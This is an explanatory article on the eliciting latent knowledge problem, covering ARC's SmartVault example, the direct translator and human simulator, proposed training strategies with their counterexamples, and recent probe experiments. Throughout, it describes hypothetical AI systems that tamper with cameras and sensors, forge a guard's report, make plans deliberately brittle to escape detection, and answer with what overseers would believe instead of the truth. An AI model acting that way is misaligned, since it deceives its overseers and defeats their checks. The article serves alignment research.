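# Proposed solutions to eliciting latent knowledge and their counterexamples

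## The problem and the two reporters

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, even on questions where people cannot check its answers. It arises because people train such systems on human judgments. A system that has learned to match those judgments may keep matching them where the humans are wrong, even though it represents the right answer internally. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave it its present form. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group that Christiano founded, and Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

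Researchers had been asking for about ten years how to connect the concepts in an AI's model of the world with human ones before the problem was named "eliciting latent knowledge". Christiano had also described the central failure in blog posts earlier in 2021. One of them, *My research methodology* (2021), describes an AI that chooses plans by the camera footage it expects them to produce. It ends up with a plan to hack the cameras and show its overseers pleasing but false footage.

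### The SmartVault

The 2021 report turns that story into a standard example. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators against a clever thief, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault takes those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the AI searches for an action sequence whose predicted video would be rated highly.

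Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters have to go by how the video looks. But a plan that keeps the diamond safe looks the same as one that only keeps a picture of the diamond on screen. Actions that make sensors show a good outcome regardless of what happened are called *tampering*. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI may understand the trick and still allow it, because the photograph earns the same rating as the diamond.

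Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors, such as more cameras or a guard sent in to look, are worth having, but they do not want to depend on them. A capable enough planner might defeat any given set of sensors. At worst, it would incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. The researchers also dislike the idea of the owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

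They hope to use the information the predictor must have about what happened, since it could hardly predict that the camera will keep showing a perfectly still diamond unless something in its computation represented the photograph. The predictor's internal values are its *latent state*. The proposal is to add a *reporter*, a second output branch on the same network that uses the latent state to answer questions in ordinary language. If the raters could ask "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get a true answer, they could reject the bad plan without understanding how the theft worked.

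### Two ways to answer one question

How a reporter could use the latent state depends on how the predictor reasons, which nobody knows for future predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a simple case in which the predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables where arrows show dependence and each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it. Some of these variables, or nodes, represent the action sequence and the first and second parts of the video. The rest can represent anything, such as the presence of a robber or the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, computes the joint probability of everything else, and uses the result to predict the second part.

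The people who label the training data have their own, different Bayes net. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer what probably happened, and answer using the nodes in their net that are relevant to the question.

Suppose a plan ends with the photograph over the lens and the diamond in a thief's bag, and someone asks where the diamond is. The human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, so no single node gives the diamond's location.

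The *direct translator* is the reporter ARC wants. It finds the diamond among the predictor's points, checks which of the human options covers those coordinates, and sets the human node to "inside a robber's pack". Then it answers from that node, as a person would, that the diamond is gone, regardless of how the video looks.

The *human simulator* runs the human's own inference on the first part of the video, the action sequence and the predicted second part, without consulting those points. A person who sees an undisturbed diamond after a series of actions they can't understand will conclude that the vault protected it. The simulator therefore sets the node to "inside the SmartVault", and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. It fills in the human net with what the person would believe after watching, whereas the direct translator uses what the person should believe.

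Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), a precursor of the report, has the same contrast in symbols. Let *s* be a possible history of the world as the human describes it, *P* the human's probabilities over such histories, and *O*(*s*) the footage that history *s* would produce. The AI has its own histories *s′*, probabilities *P′* and footage function *O′*. For a question *q* and footage *ω*, the two policies are:

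$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

Here *Answer* computes a reply from a probability distribution over human-style histories, and *c* maps the AI's histories to human ones. IntendedAnswer, later called the direct translator, needs *c*. HumanAnswer, later called the human simulator, in effect uses *c\**(*s′*) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O′*(*s′*)) instead, which turns the AI's history into footage and then works out what a person would infer from it.

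Christiano tries both maps on a pair of histories. In REAL′ the event on camera is really happening, and in FAKE′ someone has hacked the camera to show it. The map *c* sends REAL′ to the human's REAL and FAKE′ to the human's FAKE. The detour goes through the video, which is the same in both histories, so it loses the AI's distinction between them. It sends both to REAL because people think a real event is likelier than a hacked camera.

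### Why easy questions do not settle it

Most people would first try training the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so anyone can see what is going on. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only clumsily. People label these scenes and train the reporter to match the labels, hoping that it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI takes over and the scenes get harder. Christiano and colleagues call this the baseline strategy. They find it plausible on its face because the predictor already understands the scene, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

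The two reporters give the same answers in all of these scenes. When a photograph hangs crooked over the lens, the direct translator reads this from the predictor's nodes, the human simulator predicts that a person would notice it, and both report tampering. They therefore have the same training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, so the labels give no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other.

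Christiano and colleagues don't worry about a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because ordinary regularization (a penalty in training that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well) should rule out anything so arbitrary. The human simulator is less arbitrary, because the labels came from people drawing inferences from videos, and a reporter that reproduces those inferences has in a sense found the correct rule. A single labelling mistake is enough to make training favour the human simulator, since it copies the mistake while the direct translator is penalised for being right. ARC still mostly assumes labels without mistakes, because the problem looks hard enough on clean data and a method that reliably found the direct translator there would probably tolerate a few errors.

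Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned this argument into theorems. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the difference will show only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to catch. They consider training strategies that are indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a strategy may produce an "evaluation simulator", their broader term for the human simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator.

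The proofs assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The difficulty can therefore arise without an *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts the AI uses to model the world and those people use, although a mismatch may well make it worse. The paper's title is stronger than its result. The main theorem shows only that strategies that choose between agents by their behaviour in training are not guaranteed to succeed. It does not cover strategies that have some other basis for preferring the direct translator.

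In practice, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss, finds some solutions more readily than others, and optimists about the baseline strategy expect it to find an honest one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of getting true answers from language models without labels on the task itself. In one method, which closely resembles the baseline, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to harder material. In one test the probe had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem after the researchers had given one of them, chosen at random, an irrelevant but conspicuous feature, such as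 a character in the prompt who agrees with it. No method they tried was reliably accurate on such data. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

That is evidence against relying on a model to generalize to the truth unaided. It is weaker evidence that a model would learn the human simulator, because the model tested was fairly small (Llama 3.1 8B) and what it learned instead of the truth was things like political slant and surplus punctuation, none of which required a detailed model of what a person would believe.

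Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) obtained a more hopeful result in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which uses the two reporters to motivate its method. They attach a description to each training example saying how reliable its evaluator is, and at deployment they describe an evaluator more reliable than any in training. They tested the method by having a model judge one-digit sums after training with a reward that favoured agreeing with the user. The model approved 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after the same training without descriptions, although in three of the nine training runs it still tended to agree with the user. The developers know the answers to one-digit sums, so they can tell that the method worked in this case.

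### Builder and breaker

ARC looks for something better than the baseline by playing a game with two roles, a *builder* and a *breaker*. Christiano had worked this way alone for some time, alternating between proposing a plausible algorithm and describing a plausible way it could fail. A round of the ELK version works as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail.
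3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, and can demand more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction.

The breaker has to find another test case if the builder's argument succeeds, and the builder needs another strategy if it fails. The baseline strategy failed on the test case of the two Bayes nets, in which the human simulator was the bad reporter.

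Step 5 sometimes rules out the breaker's story. In *My research methodology*, Christiano tells a failure story about an AI that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, then notices that the story is impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. But an AI whose model is merely lower-level than ours, or alien but simpler, raises the same difficulty without the contradiction.

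A builder could also object that no real neural network does tidy inference in a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that real predictors will be messier, but reply that the test case only has to be possible. It is clear what an honest reporter would do in this case, so a sound strategy should work there. They would also find it odd if a method worked on a messy real network but failed on a clean one, and they suspect that mess makes honesty harder to train.

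A *counterexample*, in this game, is a possible world in which the strategy yields a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer although the model knows better. To establish one, the breaker has to show three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should concern something concrete, and the situation should be a central case. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original has plainly stolen it. It is less clear what to say of someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.
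- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The best sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while it denies that the event took place.

The photograph over the lens meets all three criteria. ARC has no formal definition of "knows" and sets borderline cases aside because the strategies so far fail in cases that nobody would dispute. This restriction to correct answers to simple questions that people already understand is called *narrow elicitation*. It still covers many cases. Replying to readers of ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra explained that the method of a theft may be beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand the outcome, which is that the diamond is no longer in the room.

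The builder's solution must also be *competitive*. ARC starts from an "unaligned benchmark", which is an architecture, loss function and optimization procedure that a developer would use without considering honesty. The builder may change the training, and may change the architecture so that the model also answers questions, but the new training must use a similar amount of computation. The finished model must run about as fast as the benchmark and do its original job about as well. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the benchmark's own. ARC requires this because if the honest version of a powerful system costs far more than the dishonest one, somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy the dishonest one.

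The strictest rule is that a single counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject a strategy. ARC uses this *worst-case analysis* mainly because it fears running out of time. A method that works on AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, for instance because it relied on the AI being unable to outsmart people. This could happen with little warning, and if AI progress is fast, there may be no time to invent a replacement. ARC wants a method that works however far developers scale their models and whatever those models learn.

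Working on paper is also practical, because a researcher can test many strategies in the time it takes to implement one, and can do so for models far more capable than any that exist to experiment on. A common objection is that every algorithm must fail under some conditions. Christiano replied in the methodology post that he saw a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of disaster. The report gives his estimate for ELK itself as perhaps 50%. He thought failure would also be informative, because it would probably produce a simple, definite case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and casts doubt on the intuition that the problem has a solution.

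## Training data that separates truth from appearance

Under the baseline strategy, the human simulator and the direct translator do equally well in training, so a builder can try to separate them with different data. The training set would need scenes in which the video misleads people but the labeller knows what really happened. Training would then penalise the human simulator for its wrong answers, while the direct translator would still answer correctly.

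### Labels from the operator

Christiano and colleagues begin with a trusted person who runs the vault by hand and tries to fool the people watching. The operator then labels the scene, because someone who plans a trick knows more about it than someone who sees it performed. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of three of them and builds a plan around one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera works. The operator labels the scene as tampering, so a reporter that simulates this observer mislabels it.

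The breaker replies with a better human simulator. The operator's plan is still a human plan, and the observer could follow it if the operator explained it. So the human Bayes net already contains everything needed to understand the trick, and the observer failed to consider the right part of it. A reporter could check all one hundred flaws, notice that the actions exploit number 9, and give the operator's label.

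Perfect inference of this kind would take far too much computation, so the breaker instead proposes a reporter that makes the best inferences it can, in human terms, from the actions and the predicted video. This reporter fails to detect the operator's trick only when the predictor fails too, and in that case the direct translator also answers wrongly, so no scene that a human operator can stage gives the direct translator an advantage.

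The difference would appear if the AI running the vault corrupted the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no person knows about, under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator would report the tampering because the predictor represents it, but the best inference in human terms would miss it because the human net has no variable for the effect. Operator labels rule out reporters that are only as perceptive as an ordinary observer. A builder could go further by having AI assistants teach the operator new science, but after each such step the reporter might still simulate the better-informed person.

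### Extra sensors

Developers could also give the labellers more information. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers a second set of instruments, such as microphones, seismographs or more cameras. The developers never train the predictor on readings from these instruments, but they show the readings to the labellers, who may then notice tampering that the main camera missed.

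A human simulator can adapt by predicting the readings of all the sensors and what a person would infer from them together. This need not take much more computation than the original version. The AI might detect the extra sensors or infer their likely locations from the owner's past behaviour. It doesn't have to correctly identify which sensors exist, because when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would show and how a person would interpret the reading.

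A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the post that announced ARC's 2022 contest, suggested a related scheme with two cameras. One predictor sees only a blurred or partial view, and the reporter must state that predictor's beliefs. A stronger predictor that sees the whole room in sharp detail helps the labellers, so they know things the reporter does not. The reporter can adapt in the same way as before, by guessing what the sharp picture shows and predicting the verdict of someone looking at it. Where it guesses wrong for lack of information, the direct translator lacks that information too.

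Another proposal uses sensors that nobody has built. Developers install randomly chosen sensors and train a model, Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They can then ask it for the readings of many sensors that were never installed in the same scene, and show them all to a person. But every description in training referred to a real sensor. If the AI can tell which sensors exist, a description of a missing one is evidence that someone entered false data, and Predict+ may predict what would follow from that. Making the AI assume that the sensor exists, against strong evidence, could also produce very strange predictions.

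Even a Predict+ that handled such questions well might not help. Christiano imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and leave fakes in their place. If someone breaks a fake egg, the machines make a cracking sound and quickly assemble a yolk. A more realistic AI might look for sensors and tamper with each one it finds. It would have found the hypothetical sensor too, so the correct answer to "What would this sensor have shown?" may be the tampered reading.

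A contestant who had won an award disputed both points in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*. In the contestant's version, a separate AI would write step-by-step instructions for building the sensor instead of a bare description, and the predictor would include the construction in the events it predicts. People could test each design beforehand in ordinary scenes. The contestant thought the range of useful sensors was large but finite, varying in things like wavelength, scale and spacing, and that AI could help people cover it. Another AI would pick the readings most likely to make people reject the plan and explain in under five pages how to interpret them together. The contestant also argued that a small enough sensor in the right place should detect the tiny machines before they are all active.

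The building instructions answer the problem of missing sensors well, because predicting the result of a series of actions is the predictor's ordinary job and the input no longer contradicts what it has learned. The reply on tampering is weaker. If someone builds a sensor in the predicted world, the AI's machines can find it, and Predict+ may then accurately forecast a faked reading. The contestant challenged ARC to name a case that no small set of sensors would expose, but in ARC's game the builder has to show that a revealing sensor always exists and that people could understand what it revealed. The AI that picks alarming readings gets the same reward for a false alarm as for a true one, and people would have to tell the two apart by checking its five pages.

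In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center gives the same response to proposals for adding, randomising or hardening sensors. It is mainly interested in situations where nobody can prevent the AI from tampering with the sensors.

### Experiments that expose tampering

People could also investigate after the AI has acted. An owner who believes the diamond is safe might ask a second AI for an experiment that would prove it isn't. The second AI might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty.

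Christiano argues in the Alignment Research Center post on counterexamples that there may be no experiment that separates truth from appearance. The AI may have tampered with the instruments that record the result, or with the equipment that carries out the owner's commands. One hope is to run experiments through the same sensors and motors that the AI uses, since disabling them would hamper the AI too. But by then the AI may be acting through other tools or copies of itself. It could also hide the information it needs in a video that looks innocuous to people, so that its sensors stay useful to it, or it might be willing to lose some of its power to act.

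An experiment can also be a form of tampering. If the second AI can produce alarming evidence in any vault, whether or not anything is wrong, its evidence is useless. The owner could allow only actions simple enough for people to understand, but then a human experimenter would face a very powerful manipulator, and it is even less clear that any experiment would reveal the tampering.

A subtler test relies on the length of the action sequence. Undoing existing tampering might take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so a state would count as suspicious if a short sequence led to visible evidence of a problem. Christiano's counterexample is an AI whose tampering takes longer to undo the longer it has worked on it. If *T* is the number of steps spent tampering and *N* the number needed to undo it, then

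$$T=10N+100,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=\frac{T-100}{10}.$$

A simple attempt at tampering takes 200 steps and can be undone in 10. The test catches it because 10 steps reveal the problem, whereas faking the same evidence in an untouched vault would take 200. Christiano then considers 1,100 steps of tampering, which take 100 steps to undo, and writes that this is more than tampering from scratch would need. But 1,100 is too low, because 100 steps only equals the constant in the formula and is half the length of the simple attempt. Undoing *T* steps of tampering takes (*T* − 100)/10 steps, so the AI has to take more than 2,100 steps before undoing them takes longer than a fresh 200-step attempt.

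The test still fails after the correction. If a fresh attempt takes *t* steps, an AI that has tampered for more than 10*t* + 100 steps is past the crossover, and the example doesn't prevent it from tampering that long. The heavily tampered vault would then look exactly as safe as an untouched one if a fresh attempt is still possible, and safer if the AI has also blocked fresh attempts.

### Recognising covert tampering by its likeness to visible tampering

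Some tampering may destroy every means of discovering it afterwards, but people might still be able to notice it partway through. An AI that fakes a camera feed must somehow specify what the camera will show. If it specified something slightly different, such as a physically impossible scene, nearly the same actions would produce obvious tampering. People could then reject a plan because it closely resembled one with an obviously fake result, even if they didn't understand how either worked. They could also interrupt the plan halfway and run an experiment while the equipment still worked.

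The Alignment Research Center post describes a counterexample in which the AI deliberately makes its plan brittle. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing any part of the data almost certainly changes the hash. The AI's first action is to install a device that cuts power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions have a particular hash. Without the device, changing action 34,279 might have turned covert tampering into visible tampering. The same change instead shuts the AI down and no tampering takes place, so slightly altered plans don't reveal the tampering in the original.

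Brittleness could arise without any such device. In a chaotic environment, a different action at step 17 might change what is possible at step 140, so the AI would have to prepare from the start for the exact picture it would show. Covert and visible tampering might then be similar in an abstract way that the AI could recognise, but look quite different to a person comparing the two lists of actions. Rejecting every plan that resembles visible tampering would also do some harm here, because the remaining plans would include the brittle ones.

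### Simulated worlds, hidden inputs and better judges

The designers of a simulation can look up where the diamond is, so they can label training data correctly without judging a video. If they trained the reporter in a wide enough range of simulated worlds, it might keep telling the truth in the real one. In its account of the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly objects that building many extremely realistic worlds is prohibitively hard, and that a predictor trained only in crude ones would perform worse than a competing predictor trained on reality. If the predictor learns from both simulations and reality, the reporter may translate honestly in simulations and do something else in the real world. Better AI might learn to simulate the world by itself, but then people would have to elicit the simulator's latent knowledge.

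Other contestants proposed hiding random parts of the input. The hidden part might contain the clue a person needs to understand what is going on, and a human simulator would then have to guess whether the labeller had seen it. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that gives the best answer it can under this uncertainty. It can also use the fact that people only label scenes they feel confident about. Incomplete inputs are harder to work with than complete ones, but this is true for any predictor, so hiding parts of the input doesn't put the human simulator at a particular disadvantage.

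Another family of proposals uses a series of increasingly careful judges, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on, whose verdicts eventually become correct. The developers can obtain labels only from judges up to some *H*(*N*), and they hope that a reporter trained on these labels will generalise to the truth. The reporter may instead learn to simulate a somewhat better judge *H*(*M*), with *M* greater than *N*, who still misses some tampering. Tagging each label with its judge's number prevents this, because a reporter that always imitated *H*(*M*) would fail to reproduce the earlier judges' mistakes. The developers could then ask the reporter for the verdict of a judge far beyond any in training.

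ARC worries that in the tagged version, the simplest way to fit the data is to model how the labels were produced. A number that the labelling process could never have produced would then have no sensible meaning, and the most likely explanation for it may be an accident. Harris and colleagues use much the same method, and their success on one-digit sums shows that a language model can sometimes make the extrapolation ARC doubts. However, the better evaluator is easy to imagine in that case.

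### Mistakes in the labels

Some labels will be wrong whatever their source, and any predictable mistake favours the human simulator because it copies the mistake. Random mistakes do less damage because neither reporter can predict them. Christiano and colleagues note that some writers regard labelling errors as the core of the problem. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was tentatively optimistic about handling these errors in the machine learning of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI, because the best predictor of a label always models the person who gave it.

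They are less worried themselves. How many mistakes training can tolerate depends on how strongly it favours the direct translator for other reasons. Let *m* be the size of that advantage, measured in total training loss, and let *ℓ* be the loss that one confident wrong label adds to the direct translator but not to the human simulator. After *k* such labels, training prefers the human simulator if

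$$k\ell>m.$$

If *m* is positive, the developers have some room for error, and they can use it by making fewer labels count against an honest answer.

A model trained to predict people's exact answers is penalised for failing to match every arbitrary choice of words or emphasis. Christiano and colleagues suggest a more forgiving loss, which would compare each answer *A* with a generated alternative *A′* and give *A* a loss of 1 only if it is unambiguously worse. If the data are nearly perfect, an honest answer should never incur this loss. However, few forecasts are unambiguously bad. If a forecast gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it stays, the forecast is hard to call a definite mistake. They therefore propose that the predictor sample one definite account of what happened, so that the reporter has to answer yes or no about that account.

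The developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. Its objections would often leave people too unsure to label a scene, but that does no harm as long as enough confident labels remain. The critic's task looks fairly easy for a system that can predict both what happens and what people will judge to have happened, because it only has to explain where the two differ.

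Checking every label with extreme care would take a lot of work. If the reporter needs a billion labels, all of them correct, people have to get the error rate below one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think this may be possible with enough care, but they would rather concentrate the effort on fewer labels. The developers could collect some confusing scenes where the two reporters would disagree, and use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, to find the labels that push the reporter towards the human simulator in those scenes. They could then discard or recheck those labels. They would not need labels for the confusing scenes.

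Learning from fewer labels would also help. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But whatever reduces the need for labels must not itself favour the human simulator, as letting the reporter reuse the predictor's own model of people might.

### Whether easy questions carry over to hard ones

These counterexamples don't show how often a reporter trained on easy questions would fail in practice. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) designed an early experiment on this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned eight models,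 ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations, using correct labels for the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. A probe could match these labels by learning either the correct answer or the model's own output, because the two agree whenever Alice appears. The researchers tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the two differ.

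The researchers measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method reads the activations twice for each question, once with each possible answer attached, and fits a linear classifier to the pair. It averaged 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53 and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so by the researchers' calculation the method recovered 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

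Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. The method recovered 92% of the gap on whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science exam questions. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while some on later layers tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe performed nearly as well on familiar data as at the best layer, a rule that requires no labels for hard questions.

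This is evidence that ambiguous labels can lead to the honest solution. But the alternative in the experiment was a probe that read off the model's upcoming answer, rather than a human simulator, which would have to work out what a person would believe. There was no special reason for the quirky models to represent that. Bob's mistakes also came from simple rules added by fine-tuning, whereas ARC is concerned with an AI that discovers facts nobody else knows.

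Other results from the same period and soon after also supported the baseline hope. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compared language models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones. Training on easy questions recovered 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard ones gave over using no labels, though the benefit could begin to shrink when the gap in difficulty was large. The researchers could not rule out that the models had already memorised some of the hard answers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

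Later tests, which varied the difficulty more carefully, gave less encouraging results. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the subject fixed and increased the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their simplest statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones listed five cities and stated how many were in Germany. Most of the reported results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

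Probes trained on the simplest statements worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts, at least in the middle and later layers, but did much worse when the model had to count. A probe trained on lists of two cities still scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The information was in the model's activations, but labels on easier questions were not enough to locate it.

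Scores declined similarly in arithmetic, where a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. This result is harder to interpret because, under one prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59. The model may therefore not have represented the answers in a form that a linear probe could read.

Good performance on easy data also did not rule out failure on other data. In layers 4 to 10, the probe for simple city statements was almost perfect on its own task, but on the negated version it ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. The researchers attribute this to the probe having learned a surface feature tied to whether a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out that longer sentences, rather than harder reasoning, caused part of the decline they observed. They tested only models of 2 to 9 billion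 parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and only linear probes that read the last token.

Differences in task and format, as well as difficulty, can hinder transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports failures of transfer across tasks that included simple arithmetic and more complex word problems. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared familiar data, new datasets for the same kind of task, and new kinds of task, and found that performance dropped most on new kinds of task. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a probe trained on bare factual sentences could perform poorly when similar material appeared in a chat.

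How well probes transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested probes for correct answers across three datasets, comparing their accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common label. In a Llama model, the probes' lead over the baseline fell only from 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets to 15.2 on the others. In a Gemma model, the probes had a larger lead on their own datasets but on average did worse than the baseline on the others. A developer who tested only the Llama model might conclude that transfer was largely solved.

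A probe can fail even when the model has the relevant knowledge. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes cases where a probe stops working outside its training domain but a linear classifier could still recover the information. Such information seems easier to read from larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones that differed only in the final answer. With a million labels, the error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion. The number of labels needed to get halfway from chance to the best achievable error fell from about 8,200 to 240, which would leave developers more time to check each label. But the training and test statements came from the same dataset, so the improvement doesn't show that a probe trained on labels for easy questions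 would identify the truth on hard ones.

Canavan and colleagues found one case where a larger model helped with that step. Their number-comparison probe had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. It scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the 8-billion version it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that another method had reached using balanced data from the task itself. The result on the larger model is striking because comparing numbers has little to do with computer security.

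Researchers can only grade answers they can check, so these experiments use questions that are hard for the model or the probe but that people can still check. On questions nobody can check, a developer would at least want the probe's confidence to fall when its judgments are unreliable. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to maths problems with statements of political opinion, which have no correct answer. Every method trained without labels on the task assigned about the same confidence to the opinions as to the maths.

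## Improving human understanding with AI assistants

Developers could make hard questions easier for people instead of hoping that a reporter will generalize from easy questions to hard ones. Operator labels fail because an AI can exploit facts missing from the human Bayes net, such as an obscure property of transistors. People already extend that net by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". The builder's next strategy is to have AI assistants speed this up, then have people taught by these assistants operate the vault and label what happened.

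An assistant that can teach people new science could also mislead them. Three proposals try to prevent this by training AI only on tasks that break down into smaller tasks, the smallest of which a person can evaluate directly. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and criticize each other's arguments. A person picks the winner, and training rewards that AI. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into parts and gives them to copies of an AI. Developers then train a new AI to reproduce the combined answer, and the person uses copies of that AI on harder questions. In *recursive reward modelling*, developers train AIs on human evaluations, and those AIs then help people evaluate more capable AIs.

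Christiano helped invent the first two methods and has written at length about what could go wrong with them. He and his colleagues set those problems aside here by assuming that the assistants do science well and describe the results honestly. They argue that the strategy fails anyway.

This strategy defeats the previous human simulator. Suppose the assistants discover the transistor effect and explain it to the operator. The operator then uses it to corrupt the camera's memory and labels the scene as tampering. A reporter that makes the best possible inferences in the old human net does not detect the tampering, so training penalises it. The direct translator answers correctly as long as the predictor represents the effect.

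### Gradient descent may be cheaper than science

The breaker's reply is about cost:

1. Gradient descent builds the predictor's net out of whatever improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could understand it.
2. The human net, even with assistants, grows only by changes that people can follow.
3. These two processes need not acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. Some facts may be cheaper to learn by science, and others by gradient descent.
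4. An assistant that could teach people everything the predictor knows might therefore take far more computation to train than the predictor itself.
5. A competitive solution can't spend that much. When the budget runs out, the predictor still represents things that nobody has explained.
6. A reporter can make the best inferences available in the human net as it stands at that point. It matches every label, but if the AI later tampers by means that this net leaves out, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

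Christiano and colleagues illustrate step 4 with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. They argue that training a model to break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily cost much more than training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. They imagine a future in which the best models in biology are large neural networks, and people understand nothing about them except that their predictions are good.

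This is an intuition, and they offer no cost estimates to support it. ARC's game doesn't require any, because the breaker only has to describe a possible world. The builder could refute the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. The breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn about some feature of the world by a given method, so the builder could also refute the counterexample by showing that these answers can't all be true. Christiano and colleagues did not see how to do either, but they consider both legitimate moves.

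The counterexample needs only one area of knowledge that is easy for gradient descent to learn but hard to explain to people, provided that an AI can use it to tamper. Developers are unlikely to avoid such a gap by luck, because the vault's AI searches for plans that people will rate highly, including plans that exploit the gap. However, people only need to learn enough of what the predictor knows to tell whether the diamond is still there, and that part might be easy to explain even if the rest is not. The argument also depends on the competitiveness requirement, because a developer willing to pay many times the normal cost could continue the science for longer.

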